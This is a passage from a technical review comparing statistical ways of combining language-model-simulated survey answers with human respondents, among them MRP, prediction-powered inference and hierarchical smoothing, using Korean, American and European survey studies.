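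MRP can estimate an empty cell reasonably well because the neighbouring cells contain the necessary information. If women in their fifties are missing, the model estimates the effect of that age from men in their fifties and the effect of being a woman from the other age bands. Since Kim removed only one cell at a time, the men were always eligible for the sample. If a survey had missed everyone in their fifties, a case Kim did not test, MRP would have had to estimate that age band's effect without any data from it, and the simulated rates might have helped more.

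The stronger MRP tests whether a simple improvement to the statistical model helps as much as simulated answers. It adds an age effect that can borrow information from neighbouring age bands, using the BYM2 prior that PoSSUM used for states, and a term that lets the effect of sex differ by age. With 50 respondents, these changes reduced the error in held-out cells from 11.09 to 9.86 points. They made little difference in cells with respondents. The corrected EXAONE rates had an average lead of 1.56 points over ordinary MRP, which was not reliable, and their lead over the stronger MRP was only 0.34 points.

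The Gemini rates helped most as a predictor inside ordinary MRP. They reduced the error in held-out cells by 2.75 points with 50 people and by 0.93 with 800, and the reduction was reliable at every sample size. MRP with the Gemini rates had an error of 8.33 points with 50 people, while MRP alone had an error of 8.74 with 100, so adding the rates helped slightly more than doubling the human sample. It helped less than doubling the sample of the stronger MRP, which had an error of about 7.7 points with 100 people. At the same sample size, though, ordinary MRP with the rates reliably beat the stronger MRP up to 400 people. Kim did not combine the Gemini rates with the stronger MRP, so it's unclear how far the two gains would add up.

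In cells that had respondents, the Gemini rates reliably improved the estimates only with 50 people, by 1.67 points. The EXAONE rates improved on ordinary MRP by less than a point everywhere and never reliably beat the stronger version of it. Gemini's uncorrected errors were larger than EXAONE's across all eight questions, so a researcher could not have known in advance that Gemini would be more useful. Researchers therefore need to test their choice of language model separately with human answers.

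The size of the worst errors matters too. With samples of 50 and 100, the simulated rates used as a prior had the highest average error in held-out cells, but their worst cell was off by 42.4 points, compared with 49.5 for MRP and 66.5 for plain averages. The simulated rates don't change with the sample, so a few unusual respondents can't distort them. But a simulated rate could still be 50 points wrong, and the survey responses would not correct it.

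### The teenagers who were all nineteen

Two of the 14 cells cover boys and girls aged 10 to 19. The NVIDIA collection starts at age 19, so every simulated teenager was 19. In the human survey, 19-year-olds make up 15.5 per cent of this age group, and the others are mostly schoolchildren.

Kim checked whether this explains the panel's error by comparing the EXAONE answers with different groups of real young people. The simulated rates were closest to those of the 75 real nineteen-year-olds, the group the simulation described. They differed from that group by 7.5 points, from all the teenagers by 11.8 and from those aged 18 or younger by 12.9. The real nineteen-year-olds differed from the younger teenagers by 11.8 points. Kim and Cho had found the same with all eight questions. When they compared the simulated teenagers only with real nineteen-year-olds, the error fell from 22.7 to 12.6 points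 for Gemini and from 16.1 to 11.9 for EXAONE. With only 75 people in the comparison, the sizes of these gaps are rough.

More profiles, better weights or a larger model would not have solved this, because none of them adds children to the source. Poststratification makes the problem harder to notice because it gives the cell its correct share of the population, so the table looks complete. Kim's registration did not account for the mismatch, even though the earlier study had described it.

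He therefore repeated the held-out test without the two teenage cells. With 50 people, the corrected EXAONE rates beat MRP by 2.50 points, a win under the rule. But with 100 people the methods were level again, and against the stronger MRP the lead with 50 people shrank to 1.03 points and was no longer reliable. Removing the cells is defensible because the reason was who they contain, not how the panel performed there, but the choice came after the results and favours the simulated panel.

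A less visible mismatch affected older people. The survey asks about YouTube and short videos only if a person uses streaming services, and Kim and Cho applied the same rule to the simulated people. Gemini underestimated streaming among older people, so few of its older profiles passed this filter. In the 2025 panel, seven simulated women aged 70 or over were left to represent all women of that age who stream. The profiles had matched the population, but filtering them by Gemini's answers left an unusual group.

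### Why last year's survey did so well

The 2023 survey, used unchanged, had an error of 3.67 points against the 2024 results. None of the methods without an earlier wave matched this with fewer than 800 respondents, partly because the 2023 survey had 9,699 respondents and they had between 50 and 800. Kim also drew samples from the 2023 survey that were the same size as those used by the other methods. With 800 people from 2023, the plain averages had an error of 5.63 points, compared with 4.71 for 800 people from 2024 and 3.02 for MRP on the 2024 sample. Using data from a year earlier added less than a point of error, and the full 2023 survey's advantage came from its extra respondents, who had already been surveyed.

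The other reason is that the six questions concern habits that change slowly. The 2023 survey lacked the two questions about the fastest-changing behaviours. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people who had used generative AI rose from 13.7 to 31.6 per cent, and the share of streaming users who watched short videos rose from 69.6 to 86.5 per cent. When Kim used the 2024 survey to predict 2025, the error on the six slow questions was 2.55 points. Kim and Cho made the same prediction for all eight questions and got an error of 6.7 points, which implies an error of about 19 points on the two fast ones.

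A simulated panel could in principle help with such questions because it doesn't need an earlier wave. Both language models overestimated AI use in 2024 by more than 20 points, but their estimates were within 8 points of the 2025 figure. Kim and Cho generated the answers in 2026, so they can't tell whether the models extrapolated to 2025 or had read about the later figures.

Combining an old survey with new answers works well. Using the previous wave as the prior and adding 800 new respondents gave an error of 2.47 points, the lowest in the comparison. The same formula failed with the simulated rates in held-out cells, but it succeeded here because the prior's centre was nearly right. Kim recommends adding new respondents this way only when there are at least about 400, since fewer improve the estimate little or not at all.

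### Intervals that are too narrow

Kim also used all eight questions to check how often the 95 per cent intervals contained the full survey's figure. Three types of method produce intervals: MRP, simple partial pooling and the simulated rates as a prior. Their coverage ranged from 52 to 91 per cent.

MRP's coverage in the ordinary test fell from 85.8 per cent with 50 people to 81.9 per cent with 800, because the intervals narrowed around estimates that were still biased. More simulated answers reduce coverage for the same reason. MRP's bias comes from its statistical model, which assumes, for example, that the difference between men and women is the same at every age on the logit scale.

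The hardest test was predicting the following year's survey. MRP's intervals covered about 69 per cent of the 2025 results with a 2024 sample of 50 people, and 52 per cent with 800. A 2024 sample contains no information about later changes, and the intervals don't allow for them. The rapid growth in AI use and short videos probably explains much of the low coverage.

The simulated prior showed the opposite trend in the ordinary test. With Gemini's rates, coverage rose from 62 per cent with 50 people to 79 per cent with 800, because the human answers increasingly outweighed a badly centred prior. In held-out cells, which had no human answers to outweigh the prior, coverage stayed between 53 and 56 per cent. With EXAONE's rates, coverage was between 85 and 91 per cent in the ordinary test. The two language models had similar average errors, so an accuracy score alone would not have revealed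 that Gemini's rates produced much more misleading intervals.

Coverage was also poor where nearly everyone or nearly no one says yes, as with messaging apps, which 92 per cent of Koreans use, and the metaverse, which 6 per cent use. In the quarter of cells closest to 0 or 100 per cent, MRP's intervals contained the survey's figure 68 per cent of the time with 100 respondents. In the middle of the range, coverage was between 92 and 96 per cent. Kim did not establish the cause. The smoothing may be wrong at the extremes, or the problem may be that he fitted the Bayesian models to unweighted counts but compared them with weighted averages. The unweighted and weighted figures differ by 2 points on average and by 13 in the worst cell, which is large relative to MRP's total error of 3 points with 800 people.

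Adding simulated rates as a predictor did not fix the intervals' low coverage, which stayed between 80 and 89 per cent in the ordinary test. A researcher who needs reliable intervals would have to widen them using errors measured on held-out human answers.

### Limits of the Korean comparison

All these results come from one Korean household panel, with 14 cells and eight questions about media use. The 200 samples are drawn from the same people, so agreement between them shows how stable a ranking is within this survey, not whether it would hold in another. Kim therefore treats the sample sizes at which one method overtakes another as specific to this dataset. He expects the mechanisms to carry over, such as a fixed prior's inability to learn about an empty cell, but that expectation rests more on algebra than on the Korean data.

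The simulated panel was also a single fixed set of answers from two mid-2026 models. Kim did not vary the prompt, generate new answers or test a stronger language model. One change of wording had moved a simulated rate by 45 points, so another panel for the same survey could have given quite different results. Kim had previously reported a niche for the corrected panel from the same data, but he mostly argues against it in the later study, so his interest in the earlier finding does not seem to have biased the comparison. Still, nobody appears to have repeated the comparison independently.

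### Tests on other surveys

Bang and colleagues compared simulated answers with small-area methods on American political questions and got a much more favourable result. They used 246 questions from five weekly polls by *The Economist* and YouGov in October and November 2026, with results for each question reported for twenty groups defined by traits such as age, ideology and party. They again measured each method by how many respondents it was worth, this time counting respondents from the group in question.

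Methods without a language model did poorly. Giving every group the poll's overall result was worth 15 respondents, a hierarchical model that pooled across groups was worth 16, and a machine-learning method trained on the question texts and real results was worth 22. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 27 without any human answers to the question and 163 with the overall result in its prompt.

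They then drew 25 human answers per group at random from the published percentages and combined them with each method's predictions using the Fay–Herriot model. The best combination without a language model was as accurate as a random sample of 46 people per group, and the one with Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 186. For a question that splits a group evenly, the typical errors are 7.4 and 3.7 percentage points.

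This is consistent with the Korean study because the two studies compared their estimates with different methods. Bang and colleagues did not run MRP on individual respondents, which would require answers that the pollster doesn't publish. Those answers would let a statistical model learn from the poll itself that Republicans and Democrats disagree on a question. Without them, only the language model could supply that difference for a new question. In Korea, the 50 or more respondents had answered the question itself, so MRP could estimate how use declined with age.

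The subject probably matters too. Party and ideology divide Americans on most political questions, and the press reports these divisions constantly, so a language model can estimate their size well. Simulated answers are much less useful where groups hardly differ. For broad groups such as men and women, the overall result alone was as accurate as surveying 179 respondents, while the best language model without that result was only as accurate as surveying 34.

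After settling on a procedure, Bang and colleagues repeated their main tests on two later weekly polls. With the overall result in the prompt, all eleven GPT and Claude models again did better than that result alone, and they were worth 3.7 to 9.8 times as much as without it. The size of the gain may not carry over to other countries or subjects, because these polls came from the same company and mostly concerned politics around one American election.

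The previous poll result was again hard to beat. For 44 questions that the poll had asked twice within five weeks, it was as accurate as a survey of 286 respondents. Simulated answers produced without it were as accurate as a survey of 18 to 86 respondents, and averaging them with the previous result improved on it by at most 1 per cent. When the prompt included the previous result, Claude Fable 5.2 reached the equivalent of 390 respondents, while the other language models' gains were too small to distinguish from noise.

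A comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated 685 respondents in each of 30 European countries on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. The simplest baseline, the average of the neighbouring countries' human answers, came closer to each country's level of opinion than any of the simulations and ranked the countries about as well. This average is a crude version of what a spatial prior does in MRP.

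Most of the information in the simulated answers came from the name of the country. Adding it to a profile with sex, age and birth year raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from about zero to 0.52, and adding further details about the person did not consistently help. In countries with human data, such answers would add little to a regression that already includes an effect for each country.

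Wang used two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably have done better. On older surveys, Bang and colleagues found that another population's real answer to the same question was worth about 10 respondents. Their five small open models were each worth between 6 and 8, but Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23.

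## How do corrections without a hierarchical model compare?

Hierarchical models are most useful for small groups. Pollsters often want only a figure for the whole population, and they can estimate it with corrections that don't model how the bias varies between groups. The best known is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for any problem with a few correct answers and many machine predictions. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* notes that survey statisticians had long used the same formula, which they called the difference estimator.

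### Prediction-powered inference

The researcher simulates answers for N profiles that represent the population and collects human answers from a random sample of n people. The researcher also simulates an answer for each of those n people from their own profiles. If y is a real answer and ŷ a simulated one,

estimate = (1/N) Σ ŷ_i + (1/n) Σ (y_j − ŷ_j)

The sum over i covers the N profiles, and the sum over j covers the n respondents. Suppose 62 per cent of the simulated answers for 10,000 profiles are yes. Of the 100 people in the random sample, 52 say yes, but 65 of their simulated answers are yes. The average gap is −13 points, so the estimate is 62 − 13 = 49 per cent.

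The same sum in a different order is 52 + (62 − 65) = 49. The estimate starts from the human result, and the simulated answers only adjust it for chance differences between the sample and the population. Here the sample happened to include slightly too many of the kind of people the language model predicts will say yes. If the model overstated everyone's chance of saying yes by a further 10 points, the 62 and the 65 would both rise by 10 and the estimate would stay at 49.

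The average gap in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average gap in the population, whatever pattern the bias follows. PPI therefore does not assume that cells are exchangeable or that the bias changes steadily with age. But it requires human answers to the question itself, and the researcher must not have trained the language model on the same respondents, because that would make the gaps look smaller than they are.

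An unbiased estimate can still be a noisy one. The variance of the PPI estimate is

Var(ŷ) / N + Var(y − ŷ) / n

whereas the human average alone has a variance of Var(y) / n. Simulated answers are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. PPI then beats the human sample only if Var(y − ŷ) is smaller than Var(y), which requires the covariance between real and simulated answers to exceed half the variance of the simulated ones. If both kinds of answer vary equally, their correlation across people has to be above 0.5, the same threshold as for the anchor. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, the language model would have to match three people in four, when guessing matches two in four.

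A later version, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the simulated answers a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average for the profiles − simulated average for the respondents)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human average. The best λ is the slope from a regression of the real answers on the simulated ones, limited to between 0 and 1. The table shows the effective sample size of 100 human answers after each correction, assuming that real and simulated answers have equal variance and N is very large.

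| Correlation across people | Full weight (λ = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

How much PPI helps depends on the correlation between simulated and real answers, not on the accuracy of the simulated average. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, point out that a language model that gives everyone the same answer, close to the true average, is a good substitute for a survey but barely helps PPI. PPI would perfectly correct a model that rates everything exactly 10 points too high for every person, even though that model is a poor substitute for a survey.

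PPI therefore does not use information that a prior would, namely how close a language model's averages were to the truth on earlier questions. If they were usually close, a researcher could give them the weight of about 20 respondents, as Bang and colleagues did. PPI does not need the assumption behind that choice, which is that the new question resembles the earlier ones.

### Why the sample has to be random

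PPI's guarantee depends on how the human sample was drawn. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation* illustrates this with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people graded chatbot responses. The researchers drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, and analysed them as if they were random. The bias was about as large as in a typical online volunteer panel. It did not shrink as the sample grew, and the coverage of the 95 per cent intervals fell well below 95 per cent.

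PPI would not have removed this bias, because the gaps between real and predicted answers in such a sample differ from the gaps in the population. If researchers know each person's probability of selection, they can weight the person's gap by the inverse of that probability. For volunteers, nobody knows these probabilities, and estimating them with a model would bring back the kind of assumption that PPI is meant to avoid.

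### How much the correction gains

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested the correction on three American survey questions. One asked what people had eaten in the past 24 hours, which the researchers converted into calories. The other two, from the Pew Research Center's panel, asked whether people lived better than their parents had at the same age and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The researchers simulated answers with four language models, used 100 human answers as the calibration sample, and treated the average of all the human answers as the truth.

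The researchers compared the tuned weight of PPI++ with full weight, which they treat as equivalent to design-based supervised learning (Naoki Egami and colleagues, 2023). The table gives averages over the three questions. Errors are percentages of the true value, not percentage points, and the gain is the change in effective sample size compared with using the 100 human answers alone. Fine-tuning means training a language model further on examples.

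| How the answers were simulated | Error, uncorrected | Error, full weight | Error, tuned weight | Gain, full weight | Gain, tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profiles | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | −32% | 4% |
| Profiles describing past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | −36% | 7% |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | −37% | 2% |
| Fine-tuned on other survey questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | −43% | 1% |

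The paper's abstract gives the uncorrected error as 24 to 86 per cent, but the 24 per cent figure comes from a baseline that used no language model and instead reused the previous day's answers or picked options at random. The largest gain in the main results was 14 per cent, on the calorie question when the profiles included past answers. Giving the simulated answers full weight made the estimates worse, by about as much as discarding a third of the respondents.

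Nearly all of the fall in error, from between 35 and 86 per cent to about 5 per cent, came from the human answers. The tuned weights averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions. A gain of 4 per cent in effective sample size reduces the typical error by only 2 per cent, so 100 human answers alone would have been almost as accurate.

The gains were small because people with the same profile differ so much. Krsteski and colleagues show a group of white women aged 66 to 70 who weighed between 60 and 70 kilograms and followed no special diet. Their intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 calories, and the language model could not tell them apart. GPT-4o mini, the best of the four models, gained 18 per cent on this question. All four models are small by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones might do better, particularly with more detailed profiles.

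The correction doesn't require a language model, since any prediction can take the place of ŷ. On the Supreme Court question, respondents' party had a correlation of 0.51 with their answers. By the formula above, adjusting the human average for party alone should have increased the effective sample size by roughly 30 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for the simulated answers. On the other two questions, the strongest correlation with any single trait was about 0.2, which implies a gain of about 5 per cent. Krsteski and colleagues did not run this comparison, but these estimates suggest that a pollster should adjust for known traits before considering simulated answers.

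### Where to send the human respondents

A survey usually asks many questions, and a language model predicts people's answers to some of them better than others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan use this to decide how many respondents each question should get. They define a question's rectification difficulty, A, as the variance that remains after the best correction. When the best λ lies between 0 and 1,

A = Var(y) × (1 − ρ²)

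where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. If all questions matter equally and cost the same, the best number of respondents for each is proportional to √A. Suppose there are two evenly split questions and 1,000 human answers to divide between them. If ρ is 0.8 for one question and 0 for the other, then A is 0.09 and 0.25, the square roots are 0.3 and 0.5, and the questions should get 375 and 625 respondents.

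Nobody knows ρ for a new question before the survey. Ye and Yoganarasimhan therefore trained a model on past questions that had both human and simulated answers to predict A from a question's wording and options. A wrong prediction makes the estimates less precise but not biased, because the human answers to each question still determine its correction.

They tested the method on 68 questions from a dataset of digital twins, using GPT-4o's answers, and on 133 from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, using Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Compared with averaging human answers from an equal number of respondents per question, the method reduced mean squared error by 11.4 and 10.5 per cent respectively, equivalent to needing about a tenth fewer respondents. PPI++ without the reallocation reduced the error by only 3.6 and 1.5 per cent. The best weight on the model's answers was zero for 26 of the 68 questions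 and 40 of the 133.

Part of the gain from reallocation may have little to do with the language model. Where the best weight is zero, A is the variance of the human answers. Statisticians have assigned more respondents to questions with more varied answers since Jerzy Neyman's work in 1934, so a fair test of the simulated answers would compare Ye and Yoganarasimhan's rule with Neyman's.

### Consumer choice experiments

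Larger savings have come from market research, which uses conjoint experiments to estimate how much each feature of a product matters to buyers. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, used a 2020 experiment in which 1,971 Americans each made five choices between pairs of hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccines differed in seven features, such as efficacy, side effects and country of origin.

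Their method first uses the human sample to train a model that predicts a person's choice from the product features and the language model's choice. They then apply it to 1,000 choices that only the language model has made. Suppose GPT-4o picks vaccine A, but people in the human sample choose A only 60 per cent of the time in such cases. The simulated choice then counts as 0.6 of a vote for A and 0.4 of a vote for the alternatives. Finally, they fit an ordinary choice model, a version of the softmax, to these fractional votes.

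Simply pooling 1,000 GPT-4o choices with 100 human ones raised the average error in the estimated effects by 17 percentage points, while the two-step method lowered it by 8. With a fine-tuned GPT-4o, the method needed 24.9 to 79.8 per cent less human data to reach the same accuracy. In an experiment on sports cars, the same method needed 5.1 to 60.3 per cent less, depending on the language model, the prompt and the number of human choices. With 200 human choices about cars, seven of the ten reductions were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

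The largest savings come from very small samples. The saving was 79.8 per cent with 50 human choices, from ten respondents, and 24.9 per cent with 200. The fine-tuned estimates were equivalent to about 250 human choices when they used 50 real ones and about 270 when they used 200, so the extra respondents added little.

With 50 choices, the savings on vaccines were also between 72 and 80 per cent for every language model and prompt, including GPT-3.5. This suggests that much of the gain came from stabilising a very noisy estimate, which shrinkage can do without simulated answers. The human-only benchmark was an ordinary choice model without shrinkage, although hierarchical Bayesian choice models are well established in marketing.

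The method also assumes more than PPI does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify two of its assumptions. One is that the model linking human to simulated choices has the right form. In the experiments, this model was a small neural network trained on as few as 50 choices. The other is a mathematical condition that ensures the simulated choices reduce the variance. They also left out respondents who had chosen neither vaccine, because many chatbots do not allow users to opt out of vaccination, so the results do not cover the people most opposed to it. OpenAI helped fund the research, according to the *Marketing Science* version of *Large Language Models for Market Research*.

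PPI++ did worse than human choices alone on the same vaccine data. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports average errors for PPI++ of 29.7, 23.0 and 21.0 per cent at its three larger sample sizes, compared with 25.3, 19.7 and 19.0 per cent for the human choices. The intervals were almost equally wide. The simulated choices evidently tracked the human ones too weakly for PPI++ to help, since it relies only on that relationship.

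### Counting simulated answers as fewer respondents

A researcher with no human answers to the new question can use neither PPI nor the two-step method. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, instead limit the number of simulated answers, so that the interval stays wide enough to allow for the bias. They choose the limit using earlier questions that have human answers:

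1. For each earlier question, compute an interval from the first k simulated answers, widened by a fixed factor.
2. Count how often the interval misses the human average.
3. Raise k until the intervals miss too often, and keep the largest k before that point.

For a 95 per cent interval, they allow misses on only 2.5 per cent of the questions, rather than 5 per cent, because random error in the human averages hides some misses. When an interval misses the true figure, the human average lies on the far side of the true figure from the interval about half the time, and the miss is detected. Otherwise, the human average may fall inside the interval, and the miss goes unnoticed.

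On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o was worth about 58 respondents, the most of eight language models. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, 58 respondents give a margin of error of about 13 points. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models simulated which pupils would answer correctly, none was worth more than about 20 pupils. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Bang and colleagues, which are based on squared error instead of coverage.

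The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same pool as the earlier ones, much as Tan and Zrnic assume that tasks are exchangeable. It is weaker when there are few earlier questions. With the 231 in the Pew test, the theory ensures only about 86 per cent coverage for a nominal 95 per cent interval, but Huang and colleagues found that in practice the intervals missed about as often as intended or less often.

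### How these methods compare with hierarchical models

| Method | Human answers needed | Groups without human answers | What the intervals rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI and PPI++ | Random sample, same question | No separate estimate | Random selection |
| Two-step choice model | Sample, same experiment | No separate estimate | The right link between human and simulated choices |
| Limiting the simulated answers | Many earlier questions | Possible if earlier questions cover the group | Similar questions |
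| Hierarchical model | Small sample, same question | Estimate from other groups | The right pattern across groups |

PPI works least well for small groups. With 50 respondents in the Korean survey, the average for a cell has a standard error of about 27 points. If the simulated answers have a correlation of 0.35 with the real ones, PPI++ reduces the standard error to about 25. A researcher could instead apply one overall correction to every group, but this can make the estimates for some groups worse. When Krsteski and colleagues tried this on the calorie question, the error fell in six of the seven groups they list, for example from 13.9 to 8.7 per cent among men, but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent among women.

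Hierarchical models can handle unrepresentative samples better, since poststratification can correct for having too many young men, for example. Plain PPI assumes the sample is random, so with such a sample it misestimates the average gap between human and simulated answers unless the researcher weights the respondents. Neither method works if people's opinions affect whether they respond within a demographic cell.

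PPI's intervals reach their stated coverage as the random sample grows, whereas Kim's MRP intervals got worse with more respondents because the statistical model was slightly wrong. PPI's guarantee is weaker in small samples, however. In the vaccine comparison in *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research*, the coverage of PPI++ ranged from 85 to 95 per cent. Intervals based on human choices alone did only slightly better, at 88 to 98 per cent, so the language model was probably not the main cause of the low coverage.

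The number of human answers needed depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. For one national figure, pooling groups saves few answers, and PPI++ gained between 1 and 14 per cent in the tests by Krsteski and colleagues. For the 14 Korean cells, MRP without any simulated answers made 100 respondents as useful as nearly 400. A pollster who needs estimates for many small groups therefore gains far more from pooling than from PPI, while one who needs only a total can use PPI++ for a small gain with little risk.

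### Correcting each group first and smoothing afterwards

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation*, published in September 2026, combines the two approaches. It applies a correction like PPI++ to each group, then uses the corrected figures as data in a Fay–Herriot model, the hierarchical model that averages a group's own estimate with a regression prediction. The method was developed to measure how well AI systems perform on different kinds of task, with automatic grades in place of simulated answers and human grades in place of real ones. All groups share one weight λ, which keeps it reasonably stable even for small groups.

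Take the group of women in their fifties again, with a human average of 48 per cent and a standard error of 7 points. Suppose 66 per cent of the simulated answers for these respondents are yes, compared with 70 per cent for all profiles in the group, and λ is 0.5. The corrected figure is

48 + 0.5 × (70 − 66) = 50 per cent.

If the correlation is also 0.5, the standard error falls from 7 points to about 6. The regression predicts 55.5 per cent with a typical error of 5 points, so the corrected figure gets a weight of 25 / (25 + 36), or 0.41. The final estimate is about 53 per cent, with a typical error of 3.8 points. That error would be 4.1 points with smoothing alone and 6 points with the correction alone, so most of the improvement comes from the hierarchical model.

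As a group's sample grows, the weight on its own corrected figure approaches 1, and the estimate approaches the true value even if the regression is wrong. A group with no human answers has no corrected figure, so its estimate comes entirely from the regression. The simulated answers can help such a group only if they enter the regression as a group-level predictor, as in Kim's third method.

An extended version lets groups share information within larger categories, such as task types within the same benchmark. In surveys, these could be counties within states. The researchers also developed a score that uses the labelled sample to choose between smoothed and unsmoothed estimates, so no extra human answers need to be set aside.

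The method was tested on an automatically graded benchmark and on human-graded work by deployed AI agents, where the true figure for every group was known. In both, the smoothed estimates were more accurate than the group-by-group corrections, and their intervals contained the true figure about as often as stated. Both tests used random samples of tasks or interactions, which are much easier to obtain than random samples of people. The method has not yet been tested on simulated opinions, where people who refuse to take part could bias the corrected figures before they are smoothed.
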